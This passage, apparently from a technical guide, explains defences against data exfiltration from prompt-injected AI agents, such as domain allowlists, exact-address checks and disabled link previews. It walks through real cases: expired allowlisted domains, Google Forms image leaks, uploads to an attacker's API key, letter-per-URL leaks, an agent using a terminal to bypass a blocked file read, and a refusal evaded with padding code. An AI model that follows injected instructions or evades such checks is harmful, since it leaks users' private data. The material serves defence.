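This check adds very little delay, because the software has to convert the text anyway. The larger drawback is lost formatting. The shop's customer emails don't need pictures, but an assistant that draws charts has to display them, which is why Microsoft left four domains open for Bing Chat. One compromise is for the model to give a picture's ID and the software to insert the picture, as the shop does with attachments, so that the model never writes an image address. This works for charts that the company's own software has made, but not for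 a picture from a web page that the user asked about.

### Finish the check before displaying anything

A check that runs after text is displayed can still remove an offensive sentence from the screen, but it can't undo a network request that has already been sent. The safest rule is to display nothing until the whole answer has passed the check.

This doesn't inconvenience the shop's employee, who opens the email draft after the agent has finished. It is more of a nuisance in a chat. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Without streaming, the user waits the full ten seconds to start reading, instead of starting almost immediately. Nearly all of that delay comes from waiting for the model, so a faster check wouldn't help much. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists added delay, greater complexity and the occasional blocking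 of legitimate actions among the drawbacks of using several layers of defence.

Software can avoid most of the wait by holding back each paragraph only until it is complete, then checking and releasing it. Some checks need even less text. For example, software can escape HTML one character at a time, because it only has to replace each less-than sign before sending it to the browser. If Copilot had done this during streaming, the browser would never have received a working HTML image in SearchLeak.

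Escaping HTML wouldn't stop a Markdown image, because Markdown images don't contain a less-than sign. If the page converts Markdown as it arrives, the software has to hold back each image until it has received and checked the whole address.

Footnote-style links are harder to handle, because the address may not arrive until the end of the answer, long after the words it belongs to. The software can show those words as plain text and turn them into a link once the address has arrived and passed the check. Alternatively, it can stop supporting footnote-style links, which few users would notice.

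A simpler design streams the whole answer as plain text and adds the formatting at the end. The user can start reading at once, and the browser has nothing to fetch until the check is over. Tables are hard to read until the answer is complete, and the text moves when the formatting appears, but these drawbacks seem worth accepting for an assistant with access to a company's email.

Neither rule stops data from being relayed through Teams and Bing. If a permitted service will fetch any address it receives, an image that passes a correct and timely check can still leak data.

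## Lists of approved domains: Salesforce, Superhuman and Claude Cowork

Microsoft's policy permitted images from Teams and Bing, and both services would fetch a URL supplied by an attacker. Approving a domain allows everything its owner or users can do there, which may be far more than the developer intended. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers showed the same weakness in the approved-domain lists used to protect agents made by Salesforce, Google, Superhuman and Anthropic.

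### How software compares an address with a list

Suppose the shop wants its agent to link to the courier's tracking site, track.example.net. The table shows three entries the shop could write under CSP's rules.

| Entry | Accepts | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `https://track.example.net` | Any page on that site | `https://www.example.net` |
| `https://*.example.net` | Any page on any subdomain | `https://example.net` |
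| `https://track.example.net/parcels/` | Pages whose path begins with `/parcels/` | `https://track.example.net/help` |

Exact names are easy to get slightly wrong. Microsoft gives an example from its customer service software, where approving `https://www.contoso.com` still breaks links to `https://contoso.com`. A wildcard (the asterisk in the second entry) covers more addresses, but they include every subdomain the courier creates later, even one it forgets about.

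An entry that starts with the `https` protocol excludes unencrypted connections, on which anyone along the route can read the whole address. It also excludes `javascript:` addresses, which can run code when someone clicks them.

The link filter in ByteChef, an automation platform, uses slightly different rules. An entry for a domain covers every path on it, but covers subdomains only if the developer turns them on. An entry ending in `/docs` covers pages inside that folder but not `/documents`. The filter can also reject any address with a username in front of the domain, because an attacker could put an approved name there to fool a program that only searches the text for it. The filter doesn't detect domains written without `https`, although some mail clients turn them into links.

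A redirect is a server reply that directs the browser to a different address. A program that checks a draft's text can check only the first address. A browser enforcing CSP also checks the new address against the list, so an approved site can't redirect an image request to an attacker's server. But CSP ignores paths after a redirect. If the shop approved only `/parcels/` on the courier's site, a redirect from another approved address could load an image from anywhere on the courier's site.

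Google has been testing a stricter list. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) describes a header that lists the address patterns a website's page may connect to. The browser checks redirects against this list. It also checks navigation to other pages, which CSP's image and script rules don't cover. The trial was scheduled to run from Chrome 148 to Chrome 151.

### Agentforce and the expired domain

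Salesforce sells software in which companies keep records of their customers and sales. Its agents, called Agentforce, answer employees' questions about those records and draft emails. A company can also put a Salesforce form on its website, and whatever a visitor types there is saved as a record of a potential customer, called a lead.

Noma Security's *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes an attack through that form. The name fields hold at most 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, so the researchers put their instructions there. When an employee asked Agentforce to answer the lead's questions, it collected the email addresses of the company's leads and included an image in its response whose URL contained them.

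Salesforce's CSP should have stopped the browser from loading the image. The policy listed 22 domains, 15 of them with wildcards, and one of these, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Noma bought it for $5, and because the name still matched the list, the browser sent the data to Noma's server.

Noma gave the flaw a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It took only email addresses in its demonstration, but warned that an attacker could also have reached sales plans, internal messages and records of past dealings with customers.

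The same policy also approved every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where any Amazon cloud customer can run a service that logs requests. An attacker could probably have used that entry even if Salesforce had renewed its expired domain.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce had recovered the domain and started to enforce an allowlist on its agents' output. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, adds that Salesforce audited and corrected the CSP. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates the enforcement to 8 September, 17 days before Noma published its report.

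The new control uses a list called Trusted URLs, which each customer's administrator maintains. According to an older version of Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*, each entry must contain a domain and can include a port or a wildcard. The administrator chooses separately whether Salesforce pages may load images, fonts, style sheets and other content from that domain. Images are allowed by default, which is unfortunate for an agent because an administrator who only wants to permit a link may also permit an automatic fetch.

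*One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how the list works in Agentforce's chat. If the agent writes an address that isn't on the list, Salesforce replaces it with a placeholder before the browser displays the answer. This covers links, images, and addresses inside HTML and style sheets. Leaving out that last group is the kind of gap that let Rehberger send data out through a font in Copilot. The list doesn't cover the tools an agent can call. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid wildcards for sites that host users' content and to turn images off unless they need them.

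Two features make the control harder to manage. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* points out that an entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, so approving a site for one agent also approves it for every other page. Salesforce also adds domains to the CSP that don't appear in the customer's list, so an administrator who reviewed every entry there would probably not have found my-salesforce-cms.com.

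In 2026, Salesforce was still removing unapproved addresses by default. Its *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators to approve the outside sources they connect. The example is docs.google.com, a domain researchers had already used to take email from Superhuman.

### Superhuman and Google Forms

Superhuman is an email program with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack that began with an email in the user's inbox. The user didn't need to open it. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant read the email and followed the instructions in it.

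The assistant then wrote a Markdown image. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms, a questionnaire service. A form's owner can create a URL that contains the answers, and requesting that URL submits them. The image used such a URL with the user's emails as the answers, so when the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the emails to the attacker's form.

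Software normally treats loading an image as a read request, but here the request stored data. Checking for redirects wouldn't have helped, because the request ended at docs.google.com. The attacker opened the form's responses there.

A single answer could carry the full text of several emails, or parts of more than 40. They included financial, legal and medical information.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released its first fix on Tuesday. It extended the fixes to other products on 18 December and dealt with further findings on 11 January 2026, the day before PromptArmor published. PromptArmor praised the response but didn't explain how Superhuman changed the CSP.

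The researchers also found ways to leak data that didn't depend on Google. Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads web pages and connected accounts, loaded an image directly from the attacker's domain and leaked a company's quarterly finances. In the email program, the assistant's web search could open any address, so an attacker could use it to send data out regardless of the CSP.

The form trick worked again a few months later in OpenAI's Codex, an agent that had expanded from programming to general office work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* reports that one malicious email could make Codex submit the contents of other emails to a Google form. PromptArmor told OpenAI on 21 April 2026 and published on 21 May, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw. PromptArmor didn't say whether Codex had a list of approved domains that included Google's.

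### Claude Cowork and the attacker's own account

Anthropic's Claude can write code and run it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the user's system. By default, the machine could connect only to a short list of domains, mostly sites where programmers download software. The first entry was api.anthropic.com, the interface that other programs use to access Claude.

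In October 2025, Rehberger noticed that this interface also accepts files. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that each upload goes to the account whose API key (a secret code that identifies a customer) is sent with it. Anyone can get a key by opening an account, and Rehberger put his own in a malicious document. Claude read the document, saved the user's most recent conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each file could be up to 30 megabytes.

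Claude often refused, apparently because a key in the middle of a document looked suspicious. Rehberger got around this by surrounding the malicious code with harmless code.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, calling the flaw a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. On 30 October, Anthropic said that such leaks were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed the report. Rehberger proposed that the virtual machine should be able to reach only the logged-in user's account.

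The flaw remained in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday work with a user's files. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on a folder of property documents. The user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Cowork to analyse the folder. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate, which contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

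That test used Claude Haiku, a small model. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, leaked customer records in a different test with the same weakness.

Anthropic had warned users that Cowork was a research preview with particular risks and advised them not to give it sensitive files. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, the company acknowledged the risk and promised to update the virtual machine. There is little evidence about what followed. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a personal blog post, says that an update in mid-February partly fixed the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warned in 2026 that Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools aren't restricted by the list of approved domains.

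### Antigravity's default list

Google's programming tool Antigravity has an agent that can open web pages in a browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published in November 2025, reports that the browser's default allowlist included webhook.site, which gives anyone an address and shows them every request sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, which is probably why it was on the list, but an attacker can also use it to receive stolen data.

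In the demonstration, instructions hidden in a web page got the agent to collect private code and the passwords for a cloud account, then open a webhook.site URL containing both. Antigravity's file reader blocked access to the password file, but the check covered only that way of reading files, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command instead.

Google already warned new users about data leaks, so PromptArmor published the flaw without first reporting it to Google. Willison notes that Google listed such leaks as a known issue it was working to fix. As of May 2026, Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes the default list as optional. When the agent tries to open a site that isn't on the list, the user can click "always allow" to add the address permanently. A separate denylist of malicious sites overrides the user's list, but adding webhook.site to the denylist would also block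 developers who use the site for testing.

### Keeping a list safe

The shop should record who owns each approved domain, when its registration ends and which feature needs it. A program can then check the registrations regularly and warn someone before one lapses. Salesforce could more simply have deleted my-salesforce-cms.com from the policy when it stopped using the domain. Subdomains need checking too, because a company may leave a subdomain pointing to a hosting service it no longer pays for, and another customer of that service can sometimes claim the subdomain.

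A narrower entry in the list approves fewer pages, so there is less to check. Google keeps documents and forms under different paths on docs.google.com, so Superhuman could have approved the documents and excluded the forms. This would be safe only if no other approved site could redirect the browser to a form, because CSP ignores paths after a redirect.

The shop shouldn't let its software automatically load anything from a domain where an outsider can open an account and read what other people's requests contain. This is the most useful test of a domain, and it rules out Google Forms, webhook.site and rented storage that logs requests. A courier's tracking site probably passes. If staff need links to a riskier site, the shop can allow the links and still block images, but an employee who clicks a link to a pre-filled form will submit it.

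No domain or path rule would have fixed the problem in Cowork, because a legitimate upload and an upload of stolen data can go to the same address and differ only in the API key. A simple network filter can't read the key, since `https` encrypts the whole request, including the path. Anthropic could route the requests through a trusted program outside the virtual machine that removes any key the agent supplies and adds the user's own. GitHub similarly keeps the key for its AI provider away from the agent, but that alone wouldn't stop an agent from using an attacker's key.

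Redirects are hard to check in advance because if the shop's software follows a link in a draft to see where it leads, it sends the request that could leak the data. The software should check each address just before requesting it, and stop if a redirect leads to a domain that isn't on the list. Checking only when the draft is written isn't enough, because a site's owner can change the redirect later.

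Lists also have practical limits. Salesforce's *CspTrustedSite* recommends keeping the CSP header under 12 kilobytes because customers report problems when it approaches 16 kilobytes. Until February 2025, Salesforce also let administrators save badly formed addresses, which it left out of the policy. This was safe, but an administrator could see a site on the approved list that the browser still blocked.

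### Why lists are still worth having

Without a list of approved domains, an attacker needs only a server to receive the data, as in Superhuman Go, where the image could come straight from the attacker's domain. With a list, the attacker must find a service on an approved domain that will pass on or store the data, and the defender has a limited number of domains to examine. Noma called getting past the CSP essential to its attack, since the data couldn't have left otherwise.

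A bad entry is also easy to fix. Once Superhuman stops loading images from docs.google.com, the form trick can't work there again.

A shorter list of approved domains gives more protection. The shop's list can be very short, but a programming agent has to download software from sites where strangers also publish software. Rehberger thought that other domains on Claude's default list might well allow similar attacks, and Willison calls choosing domains that can't leak data "a tricky proposition".

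Lists of approved domains can break links and create extra work for users. When Salesforce began enforcing its list, customers had to add every outside feedback form and help site their agents used, or the links would stop working. Jitterbit, which makes a tool for building business applications, starts with an empty list for links in chat replies. Links to other sites appear as plain text until the sites are approved by an administrator, who can also turn the filter off by entering a single asterisk. In *Browser Allow List not available*, a post on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user who had added hundreds of addresses by hand complained about having to enter them one at a time.

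An agent that browses the web needs such a long list of approved domains that the list is likely to include another site like webhook.site. Approving individual pages rather than whole domains would be safer for such an agent.

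## Checking the exact address: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have software check where each address came from, because nobody could approve every useful page on the web by hand. If the address existed before the agent read any private data, or if someone other than the agent wrote it, the agent can't have put that data into it.

Suppose the shop's agent looks up assembly instructions for a table on the manufacturer's website. A list of approved domains that includes the manufacturer's site allows the instructions page, but also the same address with a customer's phone number added at the end. A check of the exact address allows only the original, so nobody has to decide how far to trust the manufacturer. Microsoft's rule of keeping a Copilot link only if it appeared in the retrieved material relies on similar reasoning.

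Redirects also become less dangerous, because a public address contains no private data for a site to pass on when it redirects the request.

### The first versions of url_safe

Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that Markdown images could leak data from ChatGPT. OpenAI had no bug bounty programme at the time, and he found little interest in fixing the problem. In December 2023 the company introduced its first defence, a feature called `url_safe` that checked whether an address was safe to load.

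OpenAI didn't explain what criteria `url_safe` used. Embrace The Red reports that Rehberger worked out parts of it from the outside and found ways around it. He presented some of these at the security conference Black Hat Europe in 2024. OpenAI had also left the check out of some places, including ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. Around August 2025, OpenAI strengthened `url_safe`, which stopped the attacks he had shown.

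Some requests never pass through the user's browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks. One email got the agent to send private data from the user's inbox to the attacker. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a CSP in the browser or a filter on an employer's network couldn't have blocked it.

OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to modify addresses. ChatGPT could open an address exactly as it found it but would not add anything to it, even when explicitly prompted to.

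### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware then found a way to leak data without modifying any address, which it described in *ZombieAgent*. The attacker's email contained a list of prepared addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email, found some private text and opened the address for each character in turn. The attacker could then read the text in the server's log.

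Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the text, so the researchers prepared a separate address for each character at each position. The attacker can then sort the requests after they arrive. A text of up to ten letters and digits needs 360 addresses (36 possible characters for each of ten positions).

The researchers also made the leak continue in later conversations. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by stopping ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from its memory, where it stores facts about the user. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected account, such as Gmail, in the same chat. But ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then Gmail. A malicious file could therefore make ChatGPT save to its memory an instruction to read a particular email, which contained the attacker's addresses.

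Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from opening links found in emails unless they appear in a well-known public index.

### The public-index check

OpenAI explained its use of a public index on 28 January 2026. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to load a page or an image, the check works like this:

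1. The software compares the exact address with the crawler's records.
2. If it finds a match, the agent loads the address automatically.
3. If it finds no match, it either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning.

Rehberger adds that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of the chat if the user typed it.

This works only if the crawler is independent of the conversations. If OpenAI added every address that an agent had tried to open, an address containing someone's private data could get into the index and pass the check the next time.

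The warning tells the user that the link isn't verified and may share information from the conversation with another site. It displays the address, which the user can copy or open. OpenAI advises users who notice anything odd not to open the link and to ask for another source or a summary instead.

That can be hard to judge, because many ordinary addresses contain long codes that mean nothing to a reader. An attacker could encode an email to look like one of these codes. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a more helpful version, which shows the user the information the agent would send and asks for confirmation.

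The check will also flag harmless addresses. The crawler won't have recorded a page that went up a minute ago, and it can't record most pages that require a login. If the shop's agent tried to open a customer's parcel-tracking page, the address would probably contain the parcel number and so fail the check. A customer who pasted the link into ChatGPT would avoid the problem.

By March 2026, OpenAI was using the same mechanism for pages and bookmarks in its browser, Atlas, and for searches and page visits in Deep Research. Searches need a check because the agent can put private data in a query. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in an isolated environment, which detects unexpected communications and prompts the user for consent.

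OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier, because safety training makes the agent refuse. But in tests of one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, the agent complied half the time. OpenAI also says that filters for incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks of this kind. Microsoft's classifier similarly missed the EchoLeak email.

OpenAI promises only that the check will stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through an address. A page that passes can still contain false information, text meant to manipulate the user, or another prompt injection.

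### Anthropic's web_fetch rule

In September 2025, Anthropic released `web_fetch`, a tool that lets Claude read web pages and PDFs. Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists the permitted sources as the user's messages, the results of tools that the developer runs, and earlier results from web search or `web_fetch`. Claude can't open an address it has made up, so an injection can't get it to add private data to an address and open it.

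This rule doesn't need a crawler, and it works for new pages and personal links. But it doesn't protect against an attacker's website whose address appears in one of the permitted sources. OpenAI's check would flag that address unless the crawler had already found it.

When Anthropic released the tool, Willison pointed out that many applications insert untrusted material into the user's message before sending it to the model. If the shop's software inserted a customer's email this way, every link in the email would count as an address from the user. Willison still thought that refusing addresses that Claude had constructed itself gave good protection against the most common attacks.

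Anthropic warned developers that some risk remained. It suggested that those worried about exfiltration disable the tool, limit the number of requests or restrict it to domains they knew to be safe.

### The July 2026 leak and the repair

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul got personal information out of the Claude app. Paul built a website whose pages contained links for different letters, and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's details by following them. Each page Claude opened supplied the links for the next letter. The rule allowed these links because they came from a page Claude had fetched.

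The site showed the malicious text only to Claude, so a person who checked the page in a browser would have found nothing wrong.

Paul obtained the user's name, employer and home city from Claude's memories of past conversations. *The Read-Only Lie*, by a blogger writing as dyb, adds that Paul had never told Claude the city and that Claude had inferred it from the name of a school hackathon. So a filter that compared outgoing text with Claude's stored memories might have missed the city, even if Claude had sent the whole word at once.

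Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself, so it didn't pay Paul a bounty. It then stopped `web_fetch` from following links in fetched pages. Claude could still open addresses that the user typed or that a web search returned.

That repair evidently didn't change the default for developers who build on Claude. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition of the documentation from after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, still lists links from fetched pages among the permitted sources. Developers can exclude them with the `url_sources` setting.

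Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 7 October 2026 that Managed Agents, the company's service for hosting agents, now limits `web_fetch` to addresses from the session. This service too accepts links from fetched pages, but it doesn't accept addresses from attached documents or from the output of tools that run commands or read files.

Anthropic's ordinary programming interface accepts addresses from the developer's own tools by default, which can defeat the rule. If the shop gives Claude a tool that runs code and returns its output, an injection could get Claude to write code that prints an address containing a customer's details. `web_fetch` would then open the address because it came from a tool result.

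The documentation warns about this case and shows how to exclude the tool. A developer can either block addresses from the results of named tools or accept them only from the results of named tools. The second option is safer because it also excludes any tool the developer adds later. The shop could permit addresses only from its own product database and turn off those from user messages, so links in customers' emails wouldn't count.

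The tool also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters. It refuses any address that seems to contain a password or an API key, unless that credential appears in the developer's instructions or the text of a user's message.

### How much the choice of address reveals

In ZombieAgent and in Paul's attack, the model sent data by choosing among addresses that the attacker had written. The calculation for the shop's refund emails also works here. If an agent makes n requests and can choose any of k addresses each time, it can produce kⁿ different sequences, so the requests carry at most

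n × log₂ k bits.

With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can carry about 5.2 bits. The agent could send a 16-digit card number (about 53 bits) in 11 requests with an efficient code, or in 16 if it sent one digit at a time.

An agent that could write its own addresses would need only one request to leak the same data. Web addresses can use about 85 different characters, so an address of 250 characters can hold up to about 1,600 bits, roughly 300 times as much as a choice among 36 addresses. The exact-address checks therefore make leaks much slower, but an agent that can open hundreds of pages can still leak as much as it could through one address it wrote itself.

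Paul's pages each had 27 links, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, so each request carried 4.75 bits. Dyb estimates that the name, employer and city took about 30 requests, or 143 bits in total.

Rehberger suggests that an attacker could also prepare thousands of addresses and teach the model what each one stands for. With 4,096 addresses, each request carries 12 bits, and each address could stand for a common word.

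### Forbidding repeats and limiting requests

Rehberger proposes two ways to make such leaks harder. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so a second request for the same address wouldn't reach the attacker's server. Or it could refuse to open the same address twice in one session. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did either. Anthropic keeps copies of fetched pages, but it presents this as a way to improve performance, and developers can turn it off in newer versions of the tool.

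If the agent can't repeat an address, the number of possible sequences falls from kⁿ to k × (k − 1) × … × (k − n + 1). If the attacker also can't tell the order of the requests, the number falls further, because every ordering of the same addresses looks the same. The table gives the maximum number of bits in each case.

| Rule | 36 addresses | 4,096 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten requests, repeats allowed | 51.7 | 120.0 |
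| Ten requests, no repeats | 49.7 | 120.0 |
| Ten requests, no repeats, order unknown | 27.9 | 98.2 |
| Three requests, repeats allowed | 15.5 | 36.0 |

Forbidding repeats removes only two of the 51.7 bits when the attacker has 36 addresses, and almost nothing when the attacker has 4,096. The ban matters more over a long session, because an agent limited to 36 addresses can send about 138 bits before it runs out of them.

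Neither published attack, at least in its stronger form, required opening the same address twice. ZombieAgent used separate addresses for each position in the text, so ChatGPT never had to repeat one, even for a name with a double letter. This also preserved the order of the text, whatever order the requests arrived in. In Paul's attack, each address was one character longer than the last, so none repeated.

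Limiting the number of requests works better, since the total falls in proportion to the limit. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` setting for this, but no default limit. With a limit of five, Claude could have opened Paul's first page and then sent four letters.

But the limit applies to one turn of the conversation, so Claude could have sent more letters after the user's next message. An attack that saves its instructions in the model's memory, as ZombieAgent did, could continue in a new conversation. A strict limit on the total would have to cover all of a user's conversations, which would be impractical for a research agent that opens dozens of pages for a single question.

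Software can also look for suspicious patterns in requests. Dyb notes that Paul's attack made about 30 requests in a row to the same site, with the addresses growing one letter at a time, and thinks a simple program could have detected this. The program would need to check for several signs at once, because someone reading a long manual page by page can produce a similar pattern. An attacker who knew the signs could probably avoid them.

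Another of dyb's suggestions is to let the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in the conversation. An attacker's site then couldn't lead the agent from page to page unless the user had named that site. The agent would have to ask before following links anywhere else. This would interrupt the user, but the agent could still read a manual that runs over several pages.

### Rehberger's assessment of OpenAI's check

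The public-index check makes an attacker prepare pages in advance and get OpenAI's crawler to record them. Paul could not have done this for his site as he built it, because each address contained all the letters so far, and covering every ten-character name would have taken 27¹⁰ addresses, or about 206 trillion. ZombieAgent's method takes only 270 addresses for the same names, because each address represents one character in one position.

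Rehberger doesn't think the preparation would be difficult for an attacker, because anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index. In 2023 he described the trick of using one address per letter, and OpenAI's paper on the new check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges that it still works. He calls the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex but doesn't consider the problem solved.

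He also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers won't know about the check or won't use it in new products. The first version of `url_safe` was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and the Codex leak that PromptArmor reported in April 2026, three months after OpenAI described the check, may be another example. If Codex submitted the stolen emails through the address of a Google form, as Superhuman's assistant had done, running the check would have flagged that address, because no public crawler could have recorded it beforehand.

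## Agent messages shown by other programs: email, link previews and log viewers

The shop's review screen may block all outside images, but the shop could also have the agent email a daily summary to the employee, post urgent cases in a chat channel and keep a log of everything the model writes. The mail program, the chat service and the log viewer each have their own rules for displaying the model's text, and researchers have found leaks through all three.

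### Copilot Cowork and the user's own inbox

Microsoft 365 Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends email, posts in Teams and edits files on an employee's behalf. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models but is a different product from Claude Cowork. Microsoft's *Application card* for the agent describes user approval as its "primary safety mechanism". Before Copilot Cowork sends an email or posts a message, it pauses and shows a preview for the user to approve or cancel.

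In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Cowork skips this step when the recipient is the user. Cowork sends the message immediately, and users can't change this behavior. Microsoft's card doesn't mention the exception.

The exception depended on who would receive the message, not on which servers the recipient's program would contact to display it. An email or a Teams message can include an image hosted on an outside server, which loads when the user opens the message. The exception probably seemed harmless because the user is already allowed to read everything that Cowork can read.

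In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user had found a skill online (a file of instructions for the agent on how to do a kind of task) and uploaded it. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork looked up download links for recent files and sent the user a Teams message with those links inside image addresses. Anyone with such a link can download the file without logging in. When the user opened Teams, the images loaded, and the attacker could collect the files.

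A download link is short but gives access to a whole file, so limiting how much text the agent can send would do little to reduce how much data is leaked.

The attack succeeded in all five trials, with Cowork choosing automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers set it to Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, it leaked more files because it searched for recent work more thoroughly. The user had little chance of noticing, because Cowork's list of completed actions included the Teams message but not its contents. Users can also schedule a task like the weekly review, and then nobody is watching while it runs.

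Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which stops Cowork from obtaining the links. This is very restrictive for most offices, because employees can then open the files only in a browser and can't print them or use them in the Word and Excel apps. The protection is also partial because, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), Copilot can still draw on the contents of a protected file. An injection could presumably put extracts from the file into an image address instead.

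The same guide advises companies to forbid employees from choosing "Don't ask again" when Cowork requests approval. That keeps approval in place for messages to other people, but Cowork never requests it for messages to the user.

PromptArmor presented the leak as a design risk, since Cowork, Outlook and Teams each did what Microsoft had built them to do. It reported a more conventional flaw separately, in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*. A service that copied files into and out of the isolated environment where Cowork runs code had internet access and would fetch any address that a script gave it. Microsoft learned of that flaw on 24 June 2026 and confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it. The confirmation didn't cover messages that Cowork sends to its own user.

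### Link previews

When someone posts a link in a chat application, the application often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. This is called a link preview, or unfurling. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* warned in 2024 that a prompt-injected agent could leak data this way, even if nobody clicks the link.

A link preview is harder to block than an image in a web page. Slack's own servers make the request, so a CSP in the reader's browser has no effect on it. They make it when they detect the link, so nobody needs to open the message. An ordinary web address is enough to trigger the request, even without an image.

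Link previews can leak data even when an agent is restricted in where it can post. Anthropic once published a Slack server for the Model Context Protocol that let an agent read and post messages. Users could limit posting to a single private channel, and might then reasonably have let the agent post without approval. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a test in which a malicious document got Claude to copy a message from another channel into a link and post the link in the private channel. Slack fetched the link to generate a preview, which sent the message to an outside server. As with Cowork, the data leaked even though the agent posted only to the intended recipients.

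Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later and had no plans to fix it. Rehberger couldn't tell whether his report was the reason for the archiving. People were still downloading the connector more than 14,000 times a week.

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* invited people to test their own combinations of agent and application. PromptArmor set up a website that recorded every preview request it received. Visitors could ask an agent to post a link to the site, check whether a request arrived, and report which agent had posted the link. They could also report combinations that produced no request.

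PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people often use through messaging apps, leaked data through link previews by default when used in Telegram. The preview requests stopped once Telegram previews were turned off in OpenClaw's settings. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also reports leaks in Microsoft Teams with agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building them, and lists Slack and Discord among the affected platforms. Volunteers chose what to test and report, so the results can show that a combination of agent and app leaks data, but not how common such leaks are.

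### Turning previews off in Slack

A program that posts to Slack can turn previews off for each message by setting two options to false. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* describes both options, `unfurl_links` for pages that are mostly text and `unfurl_media` for images, video and audio. Slack has to fetch an address to determine what kind of content it leads to, so a developer who turned off only `unfurl_links` would probably still leak the data through that request.

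Slack's documentation is inconsistent about which links get previews by default. According to the main text, Slack previews every link that an app posts, but the examples include a text page that gets no preview unless the app asks for one. This probably makes little difference to the risk of a leak, because Slack may fetch the page before deciding not to show a preview. Slack now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages written by a language model.

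Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* also explains how a person can hide previews, but this affects only what that person sees. Other people in the channel may still have previews on, so it would be unwise to rely on the setting to stop Slack's servers from making the request.

The sender's settings take little away from readers, who lose the title and picture but can still click the link. Clicking it would still send any data it contains. The main difficulty is that the settings apply to one message at a time, so a developer has to include them everywhere the program posts. In Anthropic's connector, that meant changing both the function that posts messages and the one that posts replies. Rehberger suggests an allowlist of domains for teams that want to keep some previews.

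### OpenAI's log viewer

An application can block a dangerous output but still leave a copy where another program will display it. OpenAI's developer platform keeps logs of the responses that its models generate for other companies' applications. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* reported in January 2026 that the log viewer displayed these responses as formatted Markdown and loaded any images in them.

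The researchers built a mock tool that helps a bank check the identity of a new customer. It combined the customer's details with information from the web, and one web source contained an injection. The model wrote an image whose address included the customer's details. A second model, used as a judge, flagged the response, and the application didn't display it. A developer then opened the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer. The viewer loaded the image, which sent the customer's passport and social security numbers and credit history to the attacker.

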